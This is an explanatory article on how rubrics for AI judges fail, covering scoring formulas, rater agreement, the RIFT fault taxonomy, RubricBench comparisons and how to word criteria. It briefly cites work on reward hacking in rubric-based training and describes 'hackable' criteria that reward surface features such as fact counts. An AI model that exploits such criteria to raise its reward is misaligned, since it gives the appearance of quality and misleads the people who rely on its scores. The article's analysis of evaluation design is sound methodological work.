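# Design failures in rubrics used by AI judges

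## How a rubric turns an answer into a score

A rubric is a list of criteria, usually weighted, for scoring an answer. Rubrics come from education, where examiners use them to mark many essays by one standard. Developers of language models adopted them because much of what they want to measure has no answer key. A program can check a sum or run code against tests, but it cannot tell whether a medical explanation is sound. A second language model, called the AI judge (some papers call it a verifier or a grader), can at least assess the explanation against each criterion.

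The alternative is to ask the judge for one overall mark, say from 1 to 10. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), who describe their open-source toolkit for scoring with rubrics in *Autorubric*, prefer separate criteria, partly because a developer can then see which criteria a system fails and which ones the judges disagree about. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in their survey of the field, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, define a rubric's criteria as explicit, structured, independent of each other and open to repeatable checking. This definition describes a good rubric, but a writer can still list criteria that overlap, that nobody can check or that have little to do with the task, and the calculation will still produce a score.

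### What the judge receives and returns

The judge is usually an ordinary language model with a long prompt. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) prints its judge prompt in full. The prompt contains the user's question, the answer, the numbered criteria and an instruction to act as an expert evaluator. For each criterion, the model returns a short explanation and a verdict of true or false. The prompt also contains two rules for doubtful cases, which are not part of the rubric but help determine the score. An answer meets a criterion with several parts only if it meets all of them, but where the wording has "such as" or "for example", one of the examples is enough.

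Other designs differ in how they call the judge, what they give it to read and how much credit it can award. Rao and Callison-Burch send each criterion to the judge in a separate call, so that one verdict does not influence the next, and they let the judge answer that it cannot assess a criterion. Mahmoud and colleagues tried judging criteria separately and together on a set of medical answers. Agreement with human experts changed by less than 1.5 percentage points, so this choice may matter less than it seems. The judge in *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) also receives source material to check the answer against, and can award any number of points up to a criterion's weight. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), the judge works from a reference text for each criterion and gives no, half or full credit.

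### A draft rubric and two answers

In an invented example, the task is to explain the seasons to a ten-year-old in at most 150 words and to say which hemisphere has summer in December. The rubric has six criteria worth 12 points in total, and there are two answers to score.

Answer A reads: "Seasons happen because of Earth's axial tilt. Our planet leans by about 23 degrees, and it takes a year to travel around the Sun. On the way, the tilt brings first one hemisphere and then the other nearer to the Sun, and the nearer one warms up and has summer. In December that is the Southern Hemisphere, so Australian children can spend Christmas at the beach, according to NASA."

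Answer B reads: "The Earth leans to one side. The half that leans towards the Sun gets its sunlight more directly, so it has summer. In December that is the southern half."

Answer A is fluent and wrong about the cause (and its appeal to NASA is as invented as the rest). The seasons come from the tilt and the changing angle of the sunlight. By coincidence the grading prompt of Mahmoud and colleagues uses the same question as an illustration, and the tilt and the Sun's changing angle make up its model of a correct reply. Answer B has this right, in plain words, without the technical term. A judge that takes the draft rubric at its word would score them like this:

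| Criterion | Points available | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and comprehensive | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Easy to follow | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Uses the term "axial tilt" | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| At least five facts | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| All facts correct | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| The writer consulted a reliable source | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Total** | **12** | **10** | **4** |

The answer that teaches a child something false gets two and a half times the score of the answer that teaches something true.

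### The weighted sum

The usual way from verdicts to a score is to add up the points for the criteria that the answer meets and divide by the points available:

$$\text{score}=\frac{\sum_i w_i v_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of criterion $i$, and $v_i$ is 1 if the answer meets the criterion, 0 if it does not, and can fall in between if the criterion has several levels. Answer A scores 10/12, or 0.83, and Answer B scores 4/12, or 0.33. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the division makes scores comparable between questions whose rubrics have different totals.

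A negative weight turns a criterion into a penalty. Suppose the drafter replaces "all facts correct" (+2) with "contains a factual error" (−2), leaving ten positive points in the rubric. Answer A earns all ten but loses two for an error, so it scores 0.80. Answer B earns two and loses none, so it scores 0.20. Rao and Callison-Burch set negative scores to 0, so once the penalties equal the positive points an answer has earned, further errors do not lower its score.

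Mahmoud and colleagues handle negative weights differently. Their formula pays an answer for each fault it avoids:

$$\text{score}=\frac{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i v_i+\sum_{i:\,w_i<0}|w_i|(1-v_i)}{\sum_i |w_i|}$$

With the same penalty criterion, Answer A again scores 10/12 and Answer B scores 4/12. A blank page scores 2/12 because it contains no factual error, whereas the first formula gives it zero. Two teams with identical criteria and verdicts can therefore report different scores, so a published score means little without its formula.

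Negative criteria can also confuse the judge, which has to return "true" when the answer has the fault and "false" when the answer is good. Mahmoud and colleagues include two worked examples of this in their prompt. Gunjal and colleagues avoid the problem by wording such criteria positively ("avoids misinformation") and giving them positive weights.

Adding up points also loses information. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) observe in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* that different patterns of verdicts can produce the same total. Under the draft rubric, seven patterns give 4 points. Answer B has one of these patterns, and a clear, comprehensive answer that cites a source but gets its facts wrong has another.

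Gunjal and colleagues also tested a version without the formula, in which the judge sees all the criteria, with labels such as "essential" and "optional", and gives one overall rating from 1 to 10. This version did somewhat better in their experiments, but nobody can trace its rating back to particular criteria, and being able to do so is a large part of the reason for having a rubric.

### Two uses of the score

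Rubric scores can be used to compare models. Rao and Callison-Burch scored three research assistants (systems that search the literature and write a report) on 65 questions about AI research, using 931 criteria weighted from 1 to 3. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, Google's system averaged 0.69, OpenAI's 0.62 and xAI's 0.58. With Gemini 3 Flash, the averages were 0.81, 0.77 and 0.62. The order was the same with both judges, but the gap between Google's and OpenAI's systems was statistically significant only with Claude. Switching from Claude to Gemini raised the OpenAI system's average by 0.15, about twice the 0.07 by which it trailed Google's with Claude as the judge.

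The other use is training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, receives a numerical reward for each, and adjusts so that answers with high rewards become more likely. Gunjal and colleagues had a small model write 16 answers to each question, had GPT-4o-mini score them against a rubric written for that question, and used the scores as rewards. *EvoRubrics* (2026) notes that the same normalised score can serve both purposes, but a wrong score misleads readers when used in a comparison and changes the model when used in training. If Answers A and B were two of the 16, the update would favour answers like A. Training also needs so many verdicts that developers are tempted to use a cheap judge. In *Rubric-Grounded RL*, calls to the judge take up most of the running time, and the design allows a stronger model to write the rubric once and a cheaper one to apply it repeatedly.

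### Reliability and content validity

In educational testing, reliability is how far repeated or independent judgments using the same rubric agree. The American Educational Research Association's testing standards, in *Reliability/Precision and Errors of Measurement* (2014), treat differences between qualified raters of the same response as a source of error. The same principle applies when the rater is an AI judge.

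Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, a standard statistic for agreement between raters:

$$\text{ICC}=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{answers}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{answers}}+\sigma^2_{\text{judges}}+\sigma^2_{\text{residual}}}$$

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between answers. It ranges from 0, where the score depends on who graded, to 1, where the judges are interchangeable. Lin had six inexpensive judge configurations mark answers to 24 questions from Taiwanese national examinations. Differences between the answers explained 95.6% of the variation in scores, and differences between the judges explained 0.2%. Judges agree more easily on examination questions like these. Most of Lin's rubrics included an official answer, and reliability dropped sharply when he removed it. On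 the open-ended research questions of Rao and Callison-Burch, two judges gave the same verdict on 78.5% of criteria, which is only moderate agreement after allowing for chance.

The ICC can be misleadingly low when marks vary little from one answer to the next. On six questions for which the examiners had published no rubric, Lin's ICC fell to 0.47, although the judges disagreed by no more points than they did on other questions. It fell because the judges gave every answer nearly the same mark.

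High reliability does not make a score right, either. Careful judges could all give Answer A 10 of 12 and be mistaken. Lin notes that judges "can agree and all be wrong", so he added two answer sheets whose marks he knew in advance. The empty sheet scored zero in all 432 gradings, and the sheet of official answers averaged 0.99 of full marks.

Content validity is how well a rubric's criteria cover what the task demands and nothing else. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) takes the term from testing theory, along with the rule that a score must be reliable to be valid, though reliability alone is not enough. Content validity is narrower than validity as a whole, and Messick argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* that a full account must also consider the consequences of using the scores. But content validity is the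 part that one can examine by comparing the criteria with the task.

Two problems threaten the validity of a score. The rubric may leave out part of what it should measure, which testing theorists call construct underrepresentation. Or the score may depend on something other than the quality in question, which produces construct-irrelevant variance. For example, a mathematics test written in long, complicated sentences partly measures reading. Both problems can be more or less severe, so *Unified validity and threats*, a teaching text on the subject, treats validity as a matter of degree.

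A spreadsheet example in *RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), also invented, shows how an omission affects scores. A user asks for a column of totals and wants the other sheets left alone. One attempt enters formulas, and another pastes in the same totals as fixed numbers, which won't update when the data changes. The two attempts tie because the rubric has no criterion requiring formulas. A third attempt enters the formulas correctly but restyles a header on another sheet. The criterion "no other sheet is modified" is unclear about whether restyling counts, so the wording also makes the score unreliable, because the verdict depends on the judge.

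### Rubric faults and judge errors

When a score looks wrong, the cause may be the rubric or the judge. A rubric fault is a defect in the criteria, their weights or the way they combine, and it remains even if the judge applies them perfectly. A judge error is a wrong verdict on a sound criterion. In the table above, Answer A beats Answer B even though every verdict follows the draft's wording, so the fault is in the rubric. If the judge had also given Answer A the two points for "all facts correct", that would have been a judge error, and Answer A would have scored 12.

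Judge errors are common and have their own causes. Mahmoud and colleagues report that, on answers from a small open model, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the majority of three stronger judges on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B, a better judge, reached 92% on both. Most of GPT-4o-mini's errors gave credit that the answer had not earned. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) isolates the judge's part more sharply by reversing the numbers attached to a rubric's levels while keeping each level's definition the same. A faithful judge would pick the same level as before, but all the judges tested shifted, by varying amounts.

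Judge errors and rubric flaws need different remedies. Judge errors can be reduced by using a stronger judge, taking the majority verdict of several judges, or putting worked examples in the prompt. Rao and Callison-Burch found that five examples raised agreement with human markers from 78.0% to 80.7% on 819 verdicts about chemistry answers. The gain was modest because 54 verdicts improved but 32 got worse. None of these remedies would help Answer B. A stronger judge would apply the draft rubric more exactly and still score the answers 10 to 4, so only a change to the rubric can alter their order.

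Aich and colleagues criticize earlier work for not separating the rubric's effect from the judge's, because it graded a rubric on how well judges agreed when using it or on how much a model improved when trained with it. Separating them takes an experiment that changes one and keeps the other fixed. Lin kept the rubric fixed and changed the judge. Hasanbeig and colleagues had one judge, with the same prompt and tools, mark the same spreadsheets under two rubrics. It passed 42.6% of the wrong ones under a simple rubric and 29.5% under their improved one. The comparison slightly favors the improved rubric, since its generator had seen how the correct spreadsheet differed from the original. Mahmoud and colleagues had strong judges compare pairs of answers with the rubric and then without it. If the same judges reverse their preference, the rubric may be at fault, but the reversal doesn't prove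 it, because judges without a rubric have biases too.

In practice, it can be hard to tell a judge's error from a flaw in the rubric. *RubricEval* (2026), which tests judges criterion by criterion, found most of them weak on criteria that demand strict checking of evidence and on criteria without a clear-cut standard. Wrong verdicts on criteria without a clear-cut standard are counted as judge errors, but wording the criterion more exactly may be a better fix than using a better judge.

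A third possible cause of a wrong verdict is the material the judge sees. Hasanbeig and colleagues collected spreadsheets that had been saved without their computed values, so they had to recalculate every file before any grader could read the totals. *Rubric-Grounded RL* cuts its source material to fit the judge's prompt. If the cut removes the deciding passage, even a capable judge applying a sound criterion will reach the wrong verdict.

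## Which faults are found in real rubrics, and how often

Counting the faults in rubrics requires first defining what a fault is. Aich and colleagues developed RIFT, the RubrIc Failure mode Taxonomy, by having experts criticise 85 rubrics from five sources, some human-written and some synthetic (written by a language model). RIFT first appeared in April 2026 and has since been revised.

### The faults on the list

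RIFT built its list of faults using grounded theory, a method from sociology that draws categories from the material instead of fixing them beforehand. Experts wrote critiques of the rubrics, a language model helped to group the critiques, and experts refined the groups. The study collected 255 expert annotations, an average of three per rubric, and revised the list in four rounds. Each fault has a definition, rules for applying it, and examples. To test for "low signal", for instance, an annotator imagines three to five answers, from weak to excellent, and asks whether the rubric would give them all similar scores.

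The April version has eight faults, and the later version has nine. The table lists them all and gives an example of each from the draft rubric on the seasons whenever that rubric contains one.

| Fault | What is wrong | Version |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective language | A criterion rests on an evaluative word, such as "clear" | Both |
| Ungrounded verification | The judge must check something but has nothing to check it against, as with "all facts correct" | Both |
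| Non-atomic criterion | One criterion bundles several checks, as in "clear and comprehensive" | Both |
| Redundant criteria | Two criteria reward the same thing, like "clear" and "easy to follow" | Both |
| Missing criteria | The rubric omits something the task demands, here the hemisphere that has summer in December | Both |
| Misaligned criterion | The criterion asks for something the task does not, such as consulting a source | Both (April: one fault with "rigid") |
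| Rigid criterion | The criterion rejects acceptable answers, such as one that explains the tilt without the term "axial tilt" | Both (April: one fault with "misaligned") |
| Hackable criterion | The criterion rewards a surface feature, as "at least five facts" does | Both |
| Low signal | The rubric as a whole barely separates good answers from bad ones | April only |
| Miscalibrated weighting | Less important criteria carry more points: five for clarity, two for correct facts | Later only |

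The draft has every fault in the table except low signal. It separates the two answers very well, only in the wrong order.

The distinction between misaligned and rigid criteria may be hard to maintain. Aich and colleagues planted faults in good rubrics and trained a classifier to recognise them, but it often confused these two. According to Chen and colleagues, the April version grouped its faults under three headings: reliability, content validity and consequential validity, which concerns the effects of using the scores. The later version keeps only the first two.

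### How far the annotators agreed

Pairs of annotators gave the same label 87% of the time. Some of that is luck, since two people who mostly answer "fault absent" will often agree without looking very hard. The kappa statistic corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. The April version gives a mean kappa of 0.64. (Its eight kappas for the individual faults average 0.68, so 0.64 may be a different kind of average.) Agreement of 87% and a kappa of 0.64 imply that chance alone would produce agreement of about 64%, and that the annotators achieved roughly two thirds of the possible improvement over chance. So experts can recognise these faults, but they still differ on about one label in eight, which makes any count of faults uncertain.

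### How common the faults are

The April version compares human-written and synthetic rubrics. These are the shares of rubrics with each of four faults:

| Fault | Human-written | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective language | 52.6% (32–73) | 86.7% (70–95) |
| Misaligned or rigid | 63.2% (41–81) | 20.0% (10–37) |
| Missing criteria | 47.4% (27–68) | 36.7% (22–54) |
| Hackable | 0% (0–17) | 13.3% (5–30) |

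The samples are small. The percentages are consistent with as few as 19 human-written and 30 synthetic rubrics, and the brackets show approximate 95% confidence intervals for those sizes. On these figures, the human-written rubrics seem to have more misaligned or rigid criteria, and the synthetic ones probably have more subjective language. The other two differences could easily be due to chance. For example, finding no hackable rubric among 19 is compatible with a true rate of one in six.

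Even the clearer differences may not be due to who wrote the rubrics. The two groups come from different collections, and some tasks may lead to rigid criteria more often than others. Most of the paper's authors work at Snorkel AI, which sells data services and so has a commercial interest in the quality of rubrics.

The later version of RIFT measures miscalibrated weighting separately. Of the 48 expert-written rubrics that could be scored, 10 tended to put more points on the less essential criteria. A panel of five expert roles, all played by GPT-5.5, decided what was essential. The figure therefore shows how often human experts' weights conflicted with a language model's opinion, not necessarily how often the experts were wrong.

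### Does a rubric with more faults give worse scores?

Aich and colleagues also compared the number of faults in a rubric with how far the judge's results differed from human judgments. The correlation was 0.162, so the number of faults accounts for less than 3% of the variation in disagreement (0.162² ≈ 0.026).

This is weak evidence that more faults are associated with more disagreement. It is far too weak to predict whether a particular rubric will mislead, and a writer who removes two of five faults has no reason to expect a measurable improvement from that alone.

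The result also doesn't show that faults are harmless. A plain count gives a duplicate criterion about style the same weight as a missing criterion about the cause of the seasons, though the missing one is likely to do far more damage. Judge errors also create disagreement that no count of rubric faults could explain. The correlation was measured only on two synthetic collections, OpenRubrics and AutoRubrics, so it can't be assumed to hold for human-written rubrics.

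### Human-written rubrics against a model's own

Better evidence comes from experiments that change only the rubric. For *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,147 pairs of answers for which people had already chosen the better one. The researchers favoured difficult pairs, including many where the worse answer was at least 1.5 times as long, better formatted or more confident in tone. Two annotators independently wrote a rubric for each task without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer merged the two versions and removed anything subjective or inessential.

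Each judge then picked the better answer with no rubric, with a rubric it had written itself, and with the human one. GPT-5.1 was right 51.5% of the time without a rubric, 54.6% with its own and 82.9% with the human rubric. Across seven models, the human rubrics beat the models' own by 22 to 28 percentage points. Chen and colleagues report the average gain as "27%", meaning percentage points. DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, rose from 57.8% to 84.9%, which is 27 points but a relative gain of nearly half. Without a rubric, two of the judges did clearly worse than the 50% expected from guessing, a sign of how deceptive the pairs are. The gap between human and model-written rubrics is probably smaller on ordinary answers.

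More computation didn't help. GPT-4o-mini scored 48.0% with 4 generated rubrics and 46.8% with 32. Gemini 3 Flash scored 75.4% with two criteria picked at random from the human rubric, but 58.0% with a full rubric it had generated itself.

The models' omissions seem to matter most. One user asks how much savings of 120,000 will be worth in 30 years but gives no interest rate. The human rubric requires the answer to point out that the rate is missing and ask for it. The machine-written rubric checks the arithmetic, so it favours an answer that assumes 3%. The gap between human and machine-written rubrics was widest on safety questions, where a good answer may have to refuse. On these questions, Gemini 3 Flash was right 25.3% of the time with its own criteria and 91.3% with the human ones.

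Zhang and colleagues also matched generated criteria against human ones. Five generation methods recovered between 26% and 54% of the human criteria, and between 54% and 76% of the criteria they generated matched nothing in the human rubric. They call the second figure a "hallucination rate", and *RubricRAG* (2026) uses the same word for generated criteria that match nothing in a set of human-written medical rubrics. The word is too harsh, and the low recovery rate is more worrying. Most human rubrics in RubricBench have only four to six criteria, because the annotators had instructions to list the essentials. One generator produced 15 on average. If it had found all six human criteria, once each, the other nine would still have counted as hallucinations, however sensible they were.

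### Whose criteria are more rigid?

RubricBench seems to contradict RIFT on whether humans or machines write more rigid criteria. In RubricBench, 13.7% of machine-written criteria were strict without being necessary, compared with 8.4% of human-written ones. In RIFT's sample, misaligned or rigid criteria were more common in human-written rubrics (63.2%) than in machine-written ones (20.0%).

Part of the conflict may come from what is being counted. RubricBench gives a share of criteria, whereas RIFT gives a share of rubrics, and a long rubric has more chances to contain at least one bad criterion. Expert rubrics are often long. *Rubricon* (2026), a paper on generating and refining rubrics, reports an average of 16.6 criteria in the expert rubrics of PRBench, a benchmark of legal and financial questions, and 9.3 in those that the OpenRubrics method generates for the same benchmark. Human rubrics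 could therefore look slightly worse even if their individual criteria were better. For example, if 8.4% of human criteria and 13.7% of machine criteria were bad, independently of each other, about 78% of human rubrics with 17 criteria would contain at least one bad criterion, against 73% of machine rubrics with 9.

But length can't explain a gap as wide as 63% to 20%. The two studies also define the fault differently, and RubricBench's senior reviewer had already removed inessential criteria from the human rubrics. Other human-written rubrics may not have been reviewed this way.

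### Broad qualities and particular demands

Models do much better when asked to name broad qualities. In *Learning to Judge*, Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi (2026) asked five models to write criteria for four existing datasets of dialogues, summaries and answers to instructions, each with its own human rubric. Given only the task description, the models wrote criteria, most of which corresponded to human ones. The average share that did so across the five models was 91% for one dialogue dataset and 61% for a set of news summaries.

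These figures are far higher than RubricBench's, but they cover general qualities such as coherence and fluency, which apply to a whole dataset, while RubricBench's criteria are specific to each request. Matching a human criterion called "coherence" also doesn't show that the machine-written one is good, since both may be equally vague. And the measure counts only how many machine-written criteria have a human counterpart, so a model could score 100% and still omit half the human rubric.

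Siro and colleagues conclude that models apply their own rubrics fairly consistently but agree less with one another. Chen and colleagues see this as a reason not to generate a rubric with one model and use it with all the others. If they are right, anyone who has a strong model write the rubric and a cheap one apply it needs to check that this works for each pair of models.

### When generated rubrics come close

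A machine-written rubric can give useful scores without resembling the human one. Hong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Write Reliable Rubrics?*, studied rubrics for judging whether an AI agent has reproduced the experiments in a research paper. They generated rubrics in four ways with two models and compared them with reference rubrics, both in meaning and in the scores they gave. Augmenting the generation process substantially improved the agreement in scores, and the best version came close to the human baseline, but the similarity in meaning improved much less. This is another reason not to treat every unmatched criterion as an error.

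Hong and colleagues found that the generated rubrics were often too fine-grained, too lenient and less well adapted to the field of the paper. The first two faults may be connected, because if a rubric divides the work into many small steps that are mostly easy, an agent can score high while failing the step that matters. RIFT's list has no separate entry for criteria that are too small, though some would count as redundant or low in signal.

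*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) compared three kinds of rubric for research questions that need long answers, and the human-written ones came last. They won 28% of their matches, compared with 40% for rubrics that a language model wrote from its general knowledge and 70% for the paper's own automated rubrics. The reported significance tests only compare the paper's own method with each of the other two, so the difference between 40% and 28% may be noise. Still, human authorship doesn't guarantee a good rubric. The human rubrics that did so well in RubricBench had two independent authors and a reviewer who was told to make cuts.

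## Wording a criterion: too vague or too strict

The draft rubric on the seasons gives three points for "clear and comprehensive" but explains neither word. Answer A got all three points and Answer B got none, which makes sense if "comprehensive" means full of information. But the word could also reasonably mean that an answer covers everything the question asked, and Answer B does that by giving a cause and naming the hemisphere that has summer in December. The judge used one reading, and nobody can tell from the scores that another was possible.

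*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) describes the general phenomenon, in which a language model picks one of a word's several legitimate meanings and gives its verdict as if there were no others. The paper traces this partly to training, which favours confident answers over hedged ones, and partly to how developers use the models. For example, a judge that has to return true or false can't reply that the answer depends on what "comprehensive" means.

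Some words in criteria are ambiguous. "Harmful", for instance, can refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm. Others, like "tall", have one meaning but no sharp boundary, and many words have both problems. Defining a word removes the ambiguity but often doesn't set a sharp boundary. If "clear" is defined as "clear to a ten-year-old", the judge still has to decide how many hard words are too many.

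When judges read a vague criterion differently, their scores are unreliable. If they happen to choose the same reading, the scores look highly reliable, but the rubric may be measuring something its writer never chose. Gur-Arieh and colleagues think agreement may be the more troubling case, because it makes one reading look like the only one. They discuss an experiment in which several judge models applied principles from Anthropic's constitution, a set of written rules for its models' behaviour. The judges disagreed in 85% of scenarios about what would benefit humanity. The experimenters proposed refining the rules until the disagreement disappeared, whereas Gur-Arieh and colleagues take it as a sign that several positions are defensible.

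Their argument is conceptual, and they don't measure how often the collapse happens or how much harm it does. The collapse matters more for some rubrics than for others. OpenAI has proposed using a judge model to grade ChatGPT's answers for political bias, with a detailed rubric that relies on terms such as "legitimate viewpoints" and "appropriate coverage". Political traditions understand these terms differently, so the judge's reading is a political choice that no identifiable person has made or defended. When the subject is the seasons, the choice has little political significance, and the writer can simply decide what "comprehensive" should mean and say so in the criterion.

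### Giving the judge something to check

*RIFT* (Qi, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) gives annotators a test for subjective wording. The annotator looks for criteria dominated by evaluative words, such as "clear", "professional" or "engaging", and then checks whether the rubric ties those words to anything more objective. This anchor can be a checklist of things to include, a measurable threshold, a set of examples and counterexamples, or an explicit decision rule. A criterion with a meaningful anchor passes even if its wording remains somewhat subjective. A criterion that gives ten points for a "clear and sufficiently detailed" summary fails because it leaves the judge to decide what those words mean.

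To repair "clear and comprehensive", the writer can start by taking the two words apart, because an answer can be one without the other. The next step is to list what each word could mean and let the task decide. The task asks for an explanation of the seasons and for a hemisphere, within 150 words, so "comprehensive" can't sensibly mean "as much information as possible". A checklist can replace it, with one point for giving a cause of the seasons and one for saying which half of the Earth has summer in December. Both answers get both points. (Answer A's cause is wrong, but correctness has its own criterion in the draft.)

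The third point is for clarity. The task names a reader, so "clear" has to mean clear to a ten-year-old and not, say, elegantly written. The other three kinds of anchor all offer ways to pin that down:

| Anchor for "clear to a ten-year-old" | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold: no sentence is longer than 20 words | Not met (longest: 26) | Met (longest: 16) |
| Examples: "leans" counts as clear, and "hemisphere" without an explanation does not | Not met | Met |
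| Decision rule: the answer explains in everyday words any scientific term it uses | Depends on what counts as a scientific term | Met |

The threshold is the easiest to check but the worst substitute for clarity, because a sentence of 21 words can be plain. The decision rule is closest to what the writer wants, but the judge must now decide what counts as a "scientific term". Answer A more or less explains "axial tilt", since its next sentence says that the planet leans, but it never explains "hemisphere", which a ten-year-old may not know. The writer can add examples to the rule, saying that "axial tilt" and "hemisphere" need explaining but "planet" and "Sun" do not. A colleague could reasonably disagree about "hemisphere", but can now see the choice in the rubric and object to it.

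With this wording, Answer A gets two of the three points and Answer B gets all three, so their totals change from 10 and 4 to 9 and 7.

### Scales with undescribed points

If a rubric asks for a clarity score from 1 to 5 but labels only the ends, each judge has to decide what a 3 means. *Evaluating the Evaluator*, by Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues, includes two prompts for judging whether a story is logical. One gives only the word "logicality" and a range from 1 (bad) to 5 (very good). The other describes each score. A 2 is for a story in which one or two things make sense but most is absurd, and a 4 is for one that largely makes sense, with one or two exceptions. Those descriptions give the judge something to count, but the description of a 3, a story that "roughly makes sense", gives little guidance.

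For a question that asks for an explanation of the seasons, a rubric writer could give two points if the answer leaves no scientific term unexplained, one point if it leaves one unexplained, and none if it leaves more. A rubric writer who can't say how a 3 differs from a 4 probably needs fewer levels.

### Criteria that reject good answers

A criterion can also require more than the task does, or something different. In the draft, the criterion requiring the term "axial tilt" is too rigid, and the one requiring a reliable source is misaligned with the task.

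Under Qi and colleagues' test, a criterion is too strict if it requires something the user didn't request or assumes a context the task doesn't mention, such as a particular country or audience. It is also too strict if it takes points off for good practice, such as a reasonable caveat, or insists on one tool, method or format where others would do. They give an extreme example of a bad rubric for a haiku about winter, which awards half the points for at least five academic citations and the other half for a reference list in APA format.

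Suppose a user asks for Python code that reads CSV files, which are plain-text tables with values separated by commas. Qi and colleagues' sound rubric for this request checks that the code parses the file correctly and handles commas inside quotation marks, but leaves the choice of library open. If it required the popular pandas library, it would fail a working program that used Python's own csv module. Strictness is fine when it comes from the task. If the user asks for exact field names in a data file, or for at most 150 words, the rubric should require that.

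Even experts find it hard to say when a criterion is too strict. In RIFT's April version, annotators agreed about misaligned or rigid criteria 80% of the time, the lowest rate for any fault on the list, because they used different thresholds.

The effect of overly strict wording may also depend on the kind of task. For the later version, the researchers rewrote sound criteria to be stricter than the task required and had the panel of simulated experts rate how essential the criteria were, on a scale from −1 to 1. The mean rating fell by 0.87 for rubrics from GDPval, a benchmark of professional work products, but by only 0.42 for the technical checklists of Terminal-Bench, which tests work at the command line. Qi and colleagues suspect that rewriting can do more damage to criteria written in prose. These ratings are a language model's opinions of the criteria and don't measure how many good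 answers the criteria would reject.

In the seasons rubric, both repairs are easy. Rewording the criterion to "Explains that the Earth is tilted, in any words" gives Answer B the two points it lost for not using the technical term, which ties the answers at 9. Deleting the criterion about the source takes a point from Answer A, so the correct answer, B, leads 9 to 8 out of 11 points. If the writer had decided that ten-year-olds know the word "hemisphere", the two would still be tied.

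### When an anchor becomes a straitjacket

The usual fix for a vague criterion is to add an anchor, which replaces the quality being judged with a concrete sign of it. This can make the criterion too strict, because some good answers have the quality without the sign. Under one of Qi and colleagues' sample anchors, a text is clear if it "defines the term and gives one example". Answer A passes because it defines "axial tilt" and mentions Australian children at the beach. Answer B fails because its wording is so plain that it has no term to define.

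One of Qi and colleagues' model rubrics, for a professional email declining a meeting, has a similar problem. It replaces the word "professional" with specific requirements, and gives two of its points to an email that declines and proposes another time. The task doesn't ask for another time, so a courteous, final refusal would lose those points. This criterion looks faulty by their own test for misaligned criteria.

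A rubric writer can test each criterion by inventing a good answer that fails it and a bad answer that passes. If the good answer is easy to think of, the anchor should be an example rather than a requirement. "Describes the tilt in everyday words, such as 'leans'" also allows "tips" or "is at a slant", provided that the judge's instructions include a rule for "such as", as the judge prompt of Mahmoud and colleagues does. If the bad answer comes to mind first, the wording is still too loose or the anchor is the wrong sign to look for.

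Sometimes every possible wording of a criterion is either too vague or too strict, and the writer has to decide which is worse. Random disagreement over a vague criterion partly averages out across many answers and several judges, though an interpretation that all the judges share does not. With a rigid criterion, judges take points off the same kind of good answer every time. This may not matter much when the two models being compared have similar styles, but it could decide the result if one writes plainly and the other uses technical terms.

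Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a method from content moderation for handling borderline cases. The model judges each case under several paraphrases of the same policy, and if the verdicts conflict, the case goes back to the people who make the policy. A rubric writer could do the same with "a ten-year-old could follow this" and "a child of ten would understand this". Conflicting verdicts would show that the boundary needs clarifying, but the method can't reveal a misreading that the judge applies under every paraphrase. More speculatively, Gur-Arieh and colleagues also suggest giving the judge a set of decided cases and asking which of them a new case most resembles, as a court does with precedents.

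### Do judges make use of detailed wording?

In a 2025 AAAI conference paper, Murugadoss and colleagues tested how much the wording of criteria affects AI judges' scores. They used eight datasets of stories, summaries, conversations and worked solutions, which people had scored on a total of 34 criteria. In one condition, the judge saw only a criterion's name, much like an undefined "clear". In another, it also saw a definition and a description of each score. The table shows how closely the judges' scores correlated with the human ones.

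| Judge | Name only | With definition and described scores |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.468 | 0.469 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.310 | 0.313 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.349 | 0.367 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 0.367 | 0.334 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.294 | 0.352 |
| Mistral | 0.259 | 0.311 |

On average the correlation rose from 0.34 to 0.36, and the best judge gained almost nothing. Perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to the model, requires no instructions. For judging prose quality, it reached a correlation of 0.51, compared with 0.44 for prompting.

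The averages hide large differences between criteria. Descriptions made almost no difference to fluency (0.314 without them, 0.312 with them), presumably because the models already interpreted fluency as the annotators did. They helped more where a criterion had an unusual meaning. On one collection of stories, with criteria that are hard to guess from their names, the correlation rose from 0.273 to 0.340. For harmlessness it rose from 0.749 to 0.928, possibly because "harmful" is ambiguous, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues use it as an example of an ambiguous word. But perplexity had a correlation of 1.000 on the same criterion, so the data may include very few answers or very uniform marks. For insightfulness, the descriptions lowered the correlation from 0.444 to 0.339.

 

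A description can help only if it adds something to the judge's default reading of the criterion. An undefined word does no harm when that reading matches the writer's, but the writer can't know whether it does without checking. The study is also a weak test of anchoring, because some of its descriptions are as loose as "roughly makes sense". Its judges are several generations behind those of late 2026, so the effect sizes may no longer hold.

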